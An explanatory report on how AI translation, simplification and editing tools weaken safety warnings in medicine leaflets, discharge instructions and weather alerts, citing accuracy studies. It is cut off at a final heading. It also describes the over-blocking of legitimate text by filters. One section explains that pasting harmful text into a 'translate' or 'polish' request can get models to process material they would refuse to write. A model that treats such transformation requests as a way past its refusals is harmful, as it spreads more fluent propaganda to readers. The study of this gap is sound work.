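# How Translation, Rewriting and Editing Tools Weaken Safety Warnings and Pass On Disallowed Content

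## What translation, rewriting and editing tools do, and the two ways they fail

Translation, rewriting and editing tools change the form of text that a person already has. They may translate it from English into Spanish, cut it to a fifth of its length, make its tone friendlier or correct its spelling. Phones, browsers, word processors and chatbots all offer such features. A request to change the form of existing text, without adding new content, is a transformation task, and the text the user supplies is the source text. For example, asking a chatbot to make an angry email more polite is a transformation task, but asking it to write an email from scratch is not.

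People make these requests often. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which covers use up to July 2025, found that writing was the chatbot's most common use at work. In about two-thirds of writing requests, users asked the chatbot to modify text they had supplied, according to the United Nations University.

Two kinds of failure matter for safety. A warning in the source text can come out weaker than it went in. Or text that the product would refuse to write on request can come out intact, in a new language or in better prose. Two invented texts help to keep these failures apart. One is a line from a medicine leaflet, constructed as an example and not medical advice:

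> Do not take more than 4 tablets in 24 hours. Stop and call a doctor at once if your skin turns yellow.

The other, also invented, is a two-page extremist pamphlet. Its clumsy, misspelled prose praises an attack on civilians and urges the reader to join the next one.

### The path from source text to result

Suppose a clinic worker wants the leaflet line in a gentler tone for a patient handout. On a Mac, she can select the text, open Writing Tools, click Rewrite and pick Friendly, Professional or Concise (Apple, *Use Writing Tools to write, improve, and summarize content on Mac*).

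The model behind the button needs written instructions as well as the click. Writing Tools run on a general-purpose model built into the operating system, and Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for app developers, confirms that Apple steers this model with written prompts. Text that a product adds to the user's input before it reaches the model is called hidden instructions, or the system prompt. The hidden instructions for a "Friendly" button might include a sentence such as "Rewrite the following text in a warm tone and return only the result" (an invented wording). The clinic worker never sees these instructions, but they determine whether the model is told to leave doses and prohibitions unchanged.

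In the same talk, Apple says it trains its model to obey a developer's instructions over the user's text, and it warns developers never to put user text inside those instructions. A product needs that separation to handle text like the leaflet line, which consists almost entirely of commands ("do not take", "stop", "call") that the model has to rewrite rather than follow.

A content filter, a separate classifier that can block a model's input, output or both, may read the input before the model produces anything. Apple gives developers input and output filters for its model, which it calls guardrails. It counts the developer's instructions as input along with the user's text, so the instructions can trigger a filter. *Default prompt flagged with content violation*, a bug report for the web-publishing system Drupal, describes a case in which a filter on Microsoft's Azure service blocked ordinary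 translations because the product's own hidden instructions told the model to discard anything "trying to trick you". Translation worked again once the person who reported the bug deleted that line.

Next the model rewrites the text or refuses to. Refusal comes from the model's training and is separate from the filter, though a user who gets nothing back may find it hard to tell which was responsible. A developer testing a health app on a trial version of iOS 27 reported in *Foundation Models*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, that the model refused prompts that had passed the filter. The app was summarising the user's own data, and the prompts contained terms such as "progesterone" and "diabetes".

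A filter may then check the output. The details vary by product, and *Translator and Language Detector APIs*, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification for translation inside web browsers, leaves most of them open. Under the draft, the model may receive the source text alone or inside a "wrapper prompt". The browser may withhold a translation it detects as harmful, inaccurate or nonsensical, and it need not tell the requesting website why.

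The final reader sees only the result. Someone editing her own text can compare it with the original. An older version of Apple's guide describes controls for switching between the two versions, viewing each correction and reverting. The patient who picks up the handout has no such controls, and any on-screen caution appears only to the person using the tool. According to Digital Watch's *AI writing tools in Apple’s iOS 18.1 come with content restrictions*, a 2024 test version of Writing Tools warned users that it was not designed for text that contained swearing or mentioned drugs or violence, but still offered a rewrite.

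A safeguard is anything on this path that limits harm, including the model's trained refusals, its instructions, a filter or a human check. Warnings in the source text are also safeguards. For example, a pharmacist or regulator may have written "Do not take more than 4 tablets in 24 hours" before the tool receives the text to translate, rewrite or edit.

### Dedicated translation systems and large language models

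A "translate" button can use either a dedicated translation system or a large language model (LLM). A dedicated translation system is trained only to convert text from one language to another and does not follow instructions. An LLM is a general text model that follows written instructions and can do many tasks, including translation.

Microsoft's *Azure Translator in Foundry Tools Transparency Note* describes how dedicated translation systems work. The system trains a neural network on previously translated documents, then uses it to score possible translations of a new sentence and pick the highest-scoring one. Most such systems translate one sentence at a time, without access to the sentences before and after it. For some language pairs, the system translates through a third language, so Swahili may become English before it becomes Hindi.

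The leaflet's second sentence begins "Stop", and only the first sentence makes clear that this means to stop taking tablets. Many languages use different verbs for coming to a halt and for giving up a medicine. A system given only the second sentence has to choose between these verbs without the information that the sentence is about tablets.

A dedicated translation system has no place to enter instructions such as "keep every number exactly" or "do not translate incitement to violence". It is trained to translate, not to refuse, so a filter or a person outside the model would have to block the pamphlet. Even with profanity, Microsoft says it aims for a faithful translation, in which profane expressions stay profane and clean ones stay clean, though it says the system does not always manage this.

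An LLM can consider the whole leaflet together with an instruction to preserve the dose. It can also refuse to translate the pamphlet. But the same flexibility lets it change things that a dedicated system has no setting for. Microsoft's *Azure Translator API Version 2026‑06‑06 (GA)* (2026) announces a service that offers both kinds of model, but only the LLM option has tone controls. If a business asks for an informal translation of a warning, the informal tone may conflict with conveying the warning accurately.

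Users often cannot tell whether a product is using a dedicated translation system or an LLM, and products increasingly contain both. That Azure service uses the dedicated system by default, but developers can choose an LLM such as GPT-5.4 instead, according to Microsoft (2026). The person reading the translation may never learn of that choice. 石井 (2026) reported in September that Google Translate for Android in Japan now let users choose between "Advanced", which uses Google's Gemini model, and "Classic", which uses the older system.

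A single browser can use different models for different tasks. In test versions of Microsoft Edge, the experimental translation function for websites uses a specialised translation model, and Microsoft cautions that its output can be "unfair, unreliable, or offensive". The summarising and rewriting functions use a small language model instead, according to Microsoft's guide. The same pamphlet would therefore be subject to different safeguards depending on whether a website used Edge to translate or summarise it.

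Translation tools are also becoming more like chatbots. Google product manager Sheets (2026) announced in February that Google Translate would suggest alternative phrasings, explain their nuances and take follow-up questions. Choosing among phrasings is still a transformation task, but users may ask for new content in a follow-up question, and the product's ordinary rules for new content then apply.

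### A warning that loses force

In the first failure, the output keeps the subject of the warning but loses some of its force. A friendly rewrite of the leaflet line, also invented for this report, might read: "Try not to take more than 4 tablets a day, and talk to a doctor if your skin changes colour."

This is good, clear English, but "do not" has become "try not to", and the instruction to stop and the words "at once" are gone. "Yellow", which a patient can check for in the mirror, has become a change of colour. Replacing "24 hours" with "a day" may be the worst change, and it is the hardest to notice because the two seem to mean the same thing. A patient who takes four tablets at eleven at night and four more at one in the morning has followed the new wording but has taken eight tablets in two hours.

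Microsoft lists inverted negation, changed numbers or units, and omissions among the most serious errors its translation system can make. Inverted negation turns an instruction not to do something into an instruction to do it. Microsoft calls errors of this severity rare, but says automatic translation is typically "more neutral and less colorful than the original". That matters little in a product review but more in a warning, where the strength of the wording is part of the information.

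### Disallowed content that passes through

In the second failure, the tool does a good job of translating, rewriting or editing disallowed content, which is content that a product's rules forbid the model to write when asked for it directly. For example, a chatbot will probably refuse to write an extremist pamphlet, but it may translate one into French or improve its grammar if a user pastes in the text.

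*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) traces this gap to what safety training usually covers. "Explain how to build a bomb" is a harmful task whatever material comes with it, whereas "Translate this document" is a harmless task, and any harm lies in the document. Training has mostly taught models to recognise harmful tasks, so they can become what the paper calls "unwitting accomplices", processing harmful material they would otherwise have refused because the request looks routine.

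They measure the problem with a harmful response rate, the share of harmful source texts for which a model returned a harmful output on a given task. For translation, the average rate across nine models was just over one half. Translating, polishing and summarising are transformation tasks in the sense used here, but some of the study's nine tasks are not. Extending a text or writing a story from it asks for new content, so a high rate on those tasks is a different finding.

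It is debatable whether a harmful output is always a failure. Chu and colleagues judge tools by the standard of a conscientious human translator, and they cite a professional code that requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest. They also point to a man convicted of providing material support to Al Qaeda, whose conduct included translating radical books and videos into English. But translators also work for courts, police forces and historians, where refusing to translate a threat would defeat the purpose of hiring them. In the harmful response rate, a translated threat adds one to *h* whether the translation is for a prosecutor or for the person who means to send it.

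A third fault is adding harm that the source text lacked. A tool can, for instance, turn a neutral idiom into an insult or expand on instructions it was asked only to translate.

### Why both failures are laundering

Laundering happens when a tool makes text look safer, more credible or more acceptable than the original was, whether or not anyone intended it. As with laundered money, the output shows no trace of its history.

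The weakened leaflet fits this description because it makes the medicine look safer than the original did and because it reads so well. A fluent translation doesn't put readers on guard as a garbled one does, even though it may be inaccurate. Microsoft warns that a neural network can turn an awkward source sentence into a smooth one that no longer reflects the original. Proofreading helps the pamphlet by removing the misspellings and clumsy phrasing that may have led readers to dismiss it as the work of a crank. The corrected version makes the same appeal but reads as if a competent organisation wrote it.

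Either result can happen without a malicious user. The clinic worker wanted to be kind to nervous patients. An aid worker who finds the pamphlet in a language she cannot read has to translate it to learn what it is, which creates a fluent copy. She may then send that copy to a colleague to ask what to do. Apple likewise advises developers to expect people to enter text that leads to harmful output "accidentally or on purpose".

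### Where the two failures pull apart

The obvious remedy for the leaflet is to keep every prohibition, number and degree of urgency in the original. But an equally faithful translation of the pamphlet would be usable propaganda.

Telling the tool to tone down alarming language would not solve the problem. It would remove "at once" from the leaflet. It would also make the pamphlet sound more moderate, which might win it more readers and would mislead a content moderator judging whether the original incited violence.

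Refusing all such material leads to over-blocking, which means refusing or filtering text that the user had a legitimate reason to process. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, another thread on Apple's forum, developers complained that filters rejected news articles about a death and a private journal entry about a violent crime against a friend. The leaflet could be blocked too, because it mentions drugs, a maximum dose and a symptom of serious illness. OpenAI has tried to settle part of the conflict with a transformation exception in its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave. The exception lets a model transform some disallowed content if the user supplied it. Any such rule has to work with very little information, because a plain "translate" button gives the model the pamphlet but no information about who wants to read it.

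## How translation weakens a safety warning

A translation can weaken the leaflet line in at least five ways. The table gives an invented example of each, translated back into English as a bilingual nurse might read it aloud.

| Kind of loss | What the patient reads | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Call a doctor at once if your skin turns yellow." | She keeps taking the tablets while she waits for the doctor, because "stop" is gone. |
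| Reversed negation | "Take more than 4 tablets in 24 hours." | She takes an overdose on instruction. |
| Wrong number or frequency | "Do not take more than 4 tablets in 4 hours." | She can take 24 tablets in a day and stay within the limit. |
| Unexplained abbreviation | "Stop and call your PCP at once." | She does not know whom to call. |
| Command turned into advice | "It is better not to take more than 4 tablets in 24 hours." | She treats the limit as a suggestion. |

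The abbreviation example assumes that the clinic wrote "your PCP", American shorthand for a primary care physician, instead of "a doctor".

Omissions are hard to notice because the text around the gap still reads well. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a children's hospital in Seattle. The English instructions told patients who felt unwell to take their rescue and controller medicines to keep from getting worse. The translation kept the statement about feeling unwell but left out the instruction to take the medicines, and a parent reading it would find no mistake.

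A translation can reverse a warning by dropping one short word. "Not" is one of the 22 words in the leaflet line, so a translation without it would still convey 95% of the words. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows how easily such a word can be mistranslated in exam questions. A Slovenian version gave the answers "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" identical wording. In a Danish version of a law question, 200 acres became 200 hectares, an area about two and a half times as large. Software that compared only the numbers in the two texts would have missed this error because the digits were the same.

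There is less evidence on translations that turn commands into advice. Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent but not fail-safe*, sorted the errors in translated radiology reports into types such as omissions, abbreviations and numbers, but had no separate type for weakened commands. An evaluator who notices that "do not" has become "it is better not to" might record a slight change of meaning or put it down to politeness. Masking profanity can also soften a threat.

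Many recorded errors are simpler, with correct grammar but a wrong word. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) describes an Armenian translation in which an instruction to take ibuprofen for pain became an instruction to take an "anti-tank missile". Few patients would act on that. A Chinese translation in the same study was more dangerous. The patient's level of Coumadin, a blood thinner, was too high, and the English instruction was to take no more of it until a doctor had reviewed the results. The translation read smoothly and kept the prohibition, but it replaced "Coumadin" with "soybean". A patient who obeyed it would have given up soybeans and kept taking the blood thinner.

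### What tests on medical instructions have found

Much of the research uses scales like those in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material* (Chen, Acosta and Barry, 2016). Evaluators score each translation from 1 to 5 on fluency, adequacy (how much of the information it conveys), meaning and severity. On the severity scale, 1 means that an error is dangerous to the patient, 2 that it impairs care, 3 that it delays necessary care, 4 that its effect is unclear and 5 that it has no effect.

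Chen and colleagues applied the scales to six sentences from a diabetes pamphlet. Google's Chinese translation of "Take medicines the way your doctor tells you" averaged 2.33 for severity. In Spanish, a certified human translator scored 3 on that sentence, worse than Google's 4. Chen and colleagues also cite older work by Sharif and Tse, who found errors in half of the medicine labels that computer programs had translated into Spanish.

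Google Translate later improved, but unevenly. Khoong and colleagues reported in 2019 that it accurately translated 92% of sentences in emergency-department discharge instructions into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. Taira and colleagues then used it to translate 20 common instructions into seven languages and asked bilingual volunteers from outside health care whether the meaning had survived. The volunteers said it had in 94% of judgements for Spanish, 90% for Tagalog, 82.5% for Korean, 82% for Chinese, 77.5% for Vietnamese, 67.5% for Farsi and 55% for Armenian. Only two volunteers judged the Armenian, so the margin of error runs from 38% to 71%, though even 71% is far below the Spanish result.

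*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) compared Google Translate with two chatbots, ChatGPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot, on translations into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. An emergency physician adapted four sets of instructions from ones a hospital had given to patients. They covered abdominal pain, chest pain, a wrist fracture and vaginal bleeding in pregnancy, and each had five to seven sentences and 65 to 109 words. The hospital's medical translators scored the translations without knowing which tool had produced them.

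The tools had similar average scores for adequacy, fluency, meaning and severity, with 3.79 for ChatGPT-4, 3.60 for Copilot and 3.50 for Google Translate. Albanian was the only language in which one tool clearly beat another, with 3.75 for ChatGPT-4 and 3.19 for Google Translate. Yet the translators found potentially harmful errors in the output of Copilot and Google Translate, and none in ChatGPT-4's.

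Those errors concerned abbreviations and explanations of a diagnosis or test result. In the Portuguese instructions for abdominal pain, Copilot left the acronym for the condition in English. Google Translate substituted a Portuguese acronym that, according to the translator, patients would not recognise. ChatGPT-4 added an explanation of the acronym, which made its translation less literal but safer. In the Albanian instructions on bleeding in pregnancy, Google Translate turned "dates" into "appointments".

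Like the other tools, ChatGPT-4 mistranslated "reassuring" and the diagnosis in the Albanian chest-pain instructions, and it dropped "fetal" from "fetal heart rate". The translator did not rate any of these errors as dangerous.

ChatGPT-4 made no harmful errors in 12 translated texts, but this is only weak evidence that it is safe. If one in five of its translations were harmful, 12 harmless ones in a row would still occur about 7% of the time. The researchers used the public versions of the tools from September 2024, which are now old. One translator judged each language, so Albanian may have had several harmful texts and Vietnamese none partly because one translator was stricter than the other.

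The number of harmful errors is also unclear. Wu and colleagues write that Copilot and Google Translate "produced a total of five potentially harmful translation errors", which could mean five between them or five each. Their counts by language, which appear to show two affected sets of instructions in Albanian and one in Portuguese for each tool, do not resolve this.

Martos and colleagues ran a larger test, using 34 instructions that the Seattle hospital had issued to patients in 2023 and 2024. The hospital chose Microsoft's dedicated translation system over an LLM, partly because its informatics leaders feared that an LLM would invent text. Professional translators also translated every instruction. Other translators then scored 148 sections of each version without knowing whether a person or the software had produced it. The table shows how often they found an error that they expected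 to delay or impair care, or to harm the patient.

| Language | Sections with such an error: machine | Sections: professional | Whole instructions: machine | Whole instructions: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, the difference between machine and professional translation could be due to chance. In Somali, the machine translation was close to useless. More than half of the professionally translated Chinese instructions contained at least one error that the evaluators considered important. A test that compares machine translation with a perfect translation therefore sets a standard that hospitals do not meet now.

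The Vietnamese results look very different from those of Wu and colleagues, whose translator found nothing harmful. The Seattle instructions were longer, with a median of 243 words, and were not written for a study. The two studies used different tools, and Martos and colleagues also counted errors that would only delay care. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT made unacceptably many errors in Vietnamese.

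A later LLM translated discharge instructions into Spanish very well. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones, translate 100 randomly chosen instructions from a Boston hospital. Two physicians and two certified interpreters gave the translations average scores of 5.0 for completeness and severity and 4.8 for fluency. One evaluator marked down one text for translating "concussion" as *conmoción cerebral*, but the team reviewed the term and accepted it as a regional alternative.

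The team had first refined its written instructions to the model on batches of 10 to 20 real texts, so the result applies to the model used with those instructions. Someone who types "translate this" into a chatbot may get a worse translation. The result also covers only Spanish, where the dedicated system in Seattle had already matched the professionals on severity. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which ChatGPT and Google Translate came close to professional translators in Spanish and Portuguese but made significantly more clinically important errors in Haitian Creole.

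### From an inaccurate sentence to a harmed patient

Patients receive whole instructions, so accuracy per sentence can sound better than it is. Suppose an instruction has six sentences and an error in one makes an error in another no more or less likely. The chance that all six are accurate is the accuracy rate multiplied by itself six times. With the rates that Khoong and colleagues found for Spanish and Chinese, that gives:

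- Spanish: 0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61, or about 61% of instructions free of error
- Chinese: 0.81⁶ ≈ 0.28, or about 28%

Errors are not fully independent. A system that mistranslates a drug's name may do so every time the name appears, which concentrates errors in fewer instructions. The Seattle data allow a rough check on how much this matters. The instructions averaged just over four sections each. If errors were independent, about 26% of the machine-translated Spanish instructions and 90% of the Vietnamese ones would contain an important error. The actual figures were 24% and 82%, so the calculation comes fairly close. Clustering and the uneven length of the instructions could both explain why the actual figures were lower.

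Not every inaccurate sentence is harmful. Khoong and colleagues judged 8% of the Spanish sentences inaccurate and 2% potentially harmful. For the Chinese sentences, the figures were 19% and 8%. By the same calculation, about 89% of six-sentence Spanish instructions and 61% of Chinese ones would contain nothing potentially harmful.

How serious an error is depends on what it would lead the reader to do. In Martos and colleagues' scoring examples, "excessive sleeping" in place of "lethargy" has an unclear effect on care, since a parent might phone the doctor for either. Leaving out "on-call" from an instruction to ring the on-call orthopaedic resident has no effect when the telephone number is still there. But changing "nasogastric tube", which runs through the nose to the stomach, to "test tube" gets the worst score, because the sentence tells parents to check the tube's position before every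 feed. In the leaflet line, "your skin goes yellow" would be a harmless variation, but omitting "at once" could lead a patient with a failing liver to wait several days before seeking help.

Even severity scores are predictions, because the evaluators in these studies estimated consequences from the texts and did not track what happened to patients. Actual outcomes could differ if, for example, a pharmacist corrected a bad instruction or a patient ignored a good one.

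### Weather warnings

Emergency alerts leave much less time for checking. The US National Weather Service began its AI translation programme in 2021 and later chose a system from the company LILT, which it trains on translations its forecasters have checked. According to GAO's *Weather Safety* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit office, the service was translating some forecasts, watches and warnings into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. About a quarter of its forecast offices were taking part as of December 2025. *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2026) gives figures of 31 offices and up to 12 languages.

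*From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in which forecasters had an hour to correct each machine translation before the system published it. Starting from the machine's draft cut the time they needed to translate a tropical cyclone advisory from 45 minutes or more to between five and seven. For urgent warnings, the service can skip the forecaster. The system then reuses sentences that a person has already approved and generates the rest itself. The National Weather Service publishes these translations in near real time, according to its *NWS Product Translations* page, which still describes the site as experimental.

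The programme's headline accuracy figure, calculated by LILT, measures how well the system predicts the words a human editor will choose. In 2023 it reached 99% for cyclone advisories and tropical outlooks. LILT does not calculate it for text that no human edits, so it does not cover the automatic route. Readers see a notice that the translations may contain omissions and errors and that the English version is authoritative, but this is little help to people who cannot read English.

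Some of the loss comes from regional vocabulary, alert systems and other companies' tools rather than from the model. Forecasters in San Juan had long used *tronada* for a thunderstorm, until the programme found that Cuban and Mexican colleagues did not recognise the word. It now uses *tormenta* or *tormenta eléctrica*. Some alert systems cannot transmit accented letters, so the Spanish alerts sent to phones may use simpler wording to avoid them. Other companies' tools can then retranslate a correct warning. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, the National Hurricane Center posted a Spanish message on Facebook with the correct term for a storm surge, *marejada ciclónica*, which Facebook's automatic translation turned into "cyclonic dizziness" for English readers.

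Nextgov's *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the service's AI translations do not extend to Wireless Emergency Alerts, which appear on phones, or to the Emergency Alert System on radio and television. These are the most intrusive alerts. The service sends its phone alerts in English and Spanish and most of its broadcast alerts in English only. It also suspended its online translations until further notice in April 2025, then reinstated the contract on 24 April, according to Eos' *Weather Alert Translations on Hold Until Further Notice* (2025). GAO found that the project still had no measurable performance goals.

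### Back-translation and automatic scores

The doctor or forecaster who orders a translation usually cannot read it. One common check is back-translation, in which a machine translates the result back into the original language and the author compares it with the original text.

Back-translation can miss an error in the leaflet's "Stop". If the system picks the verb for coming to a halt, the patient reads an instruction to stand still, but the reverse translation is still "stop". A softened command may come back as a plain "do not", which hides that the patient's version was weaker. Back-translation can also produce false alarms, when the first translation was right and the second one introduced the error.

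Even so, back-translation can help. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese whether they would give patients Google's Chinese translations of 28 sentences from real discharge instructions. The researchers chose sentences that were prone to error. After a round without help, some physicians saw a back-translation of each sentence and others saw an automatic quality score, shown as a label such as "the meaning of the translation is consistent with the source". Physicians with quality scores made better decisions overall, taking their confidence into account, but those with back-translations caught more of the dangerous errors.

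The quality scores missed much of the danger. Bilingual physicians judged that nine of the 28 translations carried a moderate to life-threatening risk. The scoring system labelled two of these nine as consistent with the source and five as keeping most of its meaning. It gave its lowest label to the one life-threatening translation. A translated warning can keep most of its meaning and still be dangerous, as the leaflet line does when it loses the word "not".

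The National Weather Service combines the two methods. A separate model translates each translation back into English, and software compares the result with the original. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues illustrate the scores with the phrase "Tropical Weather Outlook". The machine's Spanish was identical to the preferred human translation, but was translated back as "Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics". The machine's French used a word for "forecast" where the human translator had chosen one for "overview", and was translated back as "Tropical weather forecast". On COMET, which is meant to measure similarity of meaning, the correct Spanish scored 0.72 and the less exact French scored 0.94.

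Three words are a hard test for any such measure, and the team offers them as an illustration, not as evidence of how well its system performs. But the cause is general. The software compares the original English with the English that comes back, so it gives a high score when the wording is similar, regardless of what the Spanish or French reader saw.

Seibold and colleagues found similar limits in a hospital when they used DeepL, a dedicated translation service, to translate 310 German radiology reports into English. Eight radiologists corrected the translations and rated 65% of them good or excellent. But DeepL had translated *Mehrsklerosierung*, a term for increased hardening of tissue, as "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the nervous system. All eight radiologists read the same 30 reports, and 18 of these had translations that at least one radiologist rated poor or unusable. No automatic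 method reliably identified those 18.

The human ratings may explain part of the failure, because the radiologists agreed on translation quality only slightly more than chance would predict. When the researchers counted as poor only the eight reports that at least two radiologists had rated poor, two LLMs acting as judges did moderately well. Given one poor report and one other, Claude Sonnet 4 would rank the poor one as more in need of review about 79% of the time, and GPT-5.1 about 77%. These rankings could help a hospital decide which reports to check first, but using them to leave the other reports unchecked would be risky.

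The radiologists agreed far more on which words to change than on what score to give. A clinic would get a more useful review by asking for corrections than by asking for a score out of five.

### Human review and ready-made translations

In US health care, 45 CFR 92.201 requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Accuracy is essential when the text gives a maximum dose. A bilingual receptionist could not do the required review unless she was also a qualified translator.

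eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, the US government's online version of the regulation, still included the requirement in its text dated 20 July 2026. The requirement is part of the 2024 rule on discrimination in health care. In June, HHS (2026), the federal health department, announced that a court had struck down part of that rule in a ruling on gender identity, but said that the core protections remained in effect.

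Federal policy around the requirement to review machine translations in health care has become less favourable to language access. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new rule under Title VI, the civil rights law that bars discrimination by national origin in federally funded programmes. Under the rule, the Department of Health and Human Services will no longer use disparate impact, meaning a policy's unequal effects, to determine discrimination. AILA's *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026) records that the Department of Homeland Security withdrew its 2011 guidance on language access for organisations that receive its funding, effective 14 July. Neither step repeals the review requirement.

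Review takes time that an emergency department may not have. Martos and colleagues say a professional translation most commonly takes several days, though it can arrive within 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances. Some doctors use Google Translate anyway. In the study by Mehandru and colleagues, 17% of the physicians used it monthly for discharge instructions, and another 14% used it more often.

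The alternative to an unreviewed translation may be no translation. *Unveiling the gaps*, a study of emergency-department discharges, found that 55% of patients who preferred a language other than English received instructions in that language, while 99% of English speakers received theirs in English. Only 61% of the discharge documents for patients who preferred another language explained when to come back for help, compared with 91% for English speakers. The remaining documents had no such warning to translate. Whether an unreviewed translation is better than English alone depends on the language. The Seattle results give fair support for using one in Spanish but very weak support in Somali.

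Reviewers also miss errors because fluent machine output makes it easy to approve sentences without checking them closely. *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* suggests that software should occasionally prompt translators to justify leaving a sentence unedited, much as hospital software warns doctors about drug interactions.

Ready-made translations avoid the delay because a professional translates a standard text once and the clinic reuses it. They would cover many instructions, since 27 of the 34 in the Seattle study consisted entirely of template text. A template for the leaflet could read "Do not take more than [number] tablets in [number] hours", with a checked translation of the words around the blanks. The negation and the force of the command would then be the same for every patient, though someone could still enter the wrong number.

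The Federal Communications Commission is taking this approach for phone alerts. From 2028, it will require wireless carriers to support template alerts in English and 14 other languages. A template can announce a flood, but it may have no place for local details. GAO notes that state and local alerts can contain essential information, such as evacuation orders, that Weather Service alerts do not. It also notes that most state and local alerts between 2019 and 2024 went out in English only.

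For details that no template covers, such as an appointment at a particular clinic on Thursday, Taira and colleagues recommend giving the patient the English text and having a qualified interpreter explain it aloud. The clinician then asks the patient to repeat the instructions in her own words. This catches misunderstandings whatever their cause, but the patient goes home with a page she cannot read. If she later translates it with a phone app, the clinic's duty to have machine translations reviewed does not cover that translation.

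## How simplifying, shortening and polishing weaken a safety warning

A translation is supposed to keep everything in the source text, but a user who asks a tool to simplify, shorten or polish a text is asking it to leave things out or change how the text sounds. If a "Concise" button removes the sentence about yellow skin from the leaflet, it may have done just what the user asked.

Editing can weaken a warning through selection, generalisation or a change of tone. Selection leaves out a rare but serious risk as if it were a minor detail. Generalisation removes a condition or a limit, and a change of tone turns a command into a friendly suggestion. The invented example below applies all three to the leaflet line in turn, as a user might by clicking "shorten", "simplify" and "make friendlier".

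| Step | Text after the step | What the patient no longer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | "Do not take more than 4 tablets in 24 hours. Stop and call a doctor at once if your skin turns yellow." | |
| Selection | "Do not take more than 4 tablets in 24 hours." | Yellow skin is an emergency. |
| Generalisation | "Do not take too many tablets." | The limit is four, and it applies to any 24 hours. |
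| Tone | "It's best to go easy on the tablets." | The limit is an order. |

The last version contains no false statement.

### Details that a shorter version drops

Doctors write discharge summaries mainly for other doctors, so hospitals have good reason to want simpler versions for patients. Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language*, ran an early test at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. Physicians spent six weeks refining the instructions to GPT-4, then had it turn 50 real summaries into short question-and-answer versions. The average length fell from 1,520 words to 338, and the reading level from US eleventh grade to sixth. The average score on a standard scale for how understandable patient materials are rose from 13% to 81%.

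Resident physicians then checked the new versions against the originals, with two reviewers for each. Of the 100 reviews, 54 rated the text completely correct and 18 raised a safety concern. Of the 46 reviews that found some inaccuracy, 24 reported an omission, only four reported an invention, and 18 reported another kind of error. One error in this last group was the phrase "water pills for heart problems", which could suggest heart failure to a patient who was only resuming her usual medicines.

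These counts are approximate because the two reviewers of a summary agreed only 48% of the time on whether it was completely correct. The study also did not test commands like those in the leaflet, because NYU Langone gives patients their instructions in a separate document.

Zaretsky and colleagues blame many of the omissions on their own instructions, which favoured short sentences and a short document. They worried more about invented facts, since a patient could still find any omitted fact in the original summary. But a patient who needs text at a sixth-grade reading level is unlikely to search the original, which is four times as long and written for doctors, for a fact she does not know is missing.

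The gap between omissions and inventions is sometimes smaller. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Kornblith (2025) reports on GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Of these, 47% omitted clinically relevant information and 42% contained something invented. Most of the errors were minor, with an average harm score of 0.57 out of 7, and only three reached the level of potential permanent harm. Inventions were most common in the section on the patient's plan, where a warning about what to do next would normally go.

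Invented statements can weaken a warning too. One of the four at NYU Langone was a claim that the patient's dizziness had improved, which the original did not mention. The reviewer saw no safety risk in it, but a patient who reads that a symptom has improved has less reason to watch for it. Inventions are easier to catch than omissions because a reviewer can check each sentence of the new version against the original. To find an omission, the reviewer has to start from the original and check that everything important is still there.

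Newer systems still omit information. In *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting*, patient representatives preferred reports simplified by Google's open model Gemma 3 to versions that professionals had simplified by hand, but both expert reviewers rated the human versions more complete. *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026), a news report on research at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, lists oversimplification and invented clinical details among the remaining problems.

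There is less evidence on drug leaflets. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, 62 health professionals rated medication instructions that models wrote for prescriptions. A small Llama model had a median score of 66.5 without access to patient leaflets and 79.9 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The models wrote new instructions, so the results do not show which warnings a "simplify" button would remove from an existing leaflet.

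### Limits and conditions that disappear

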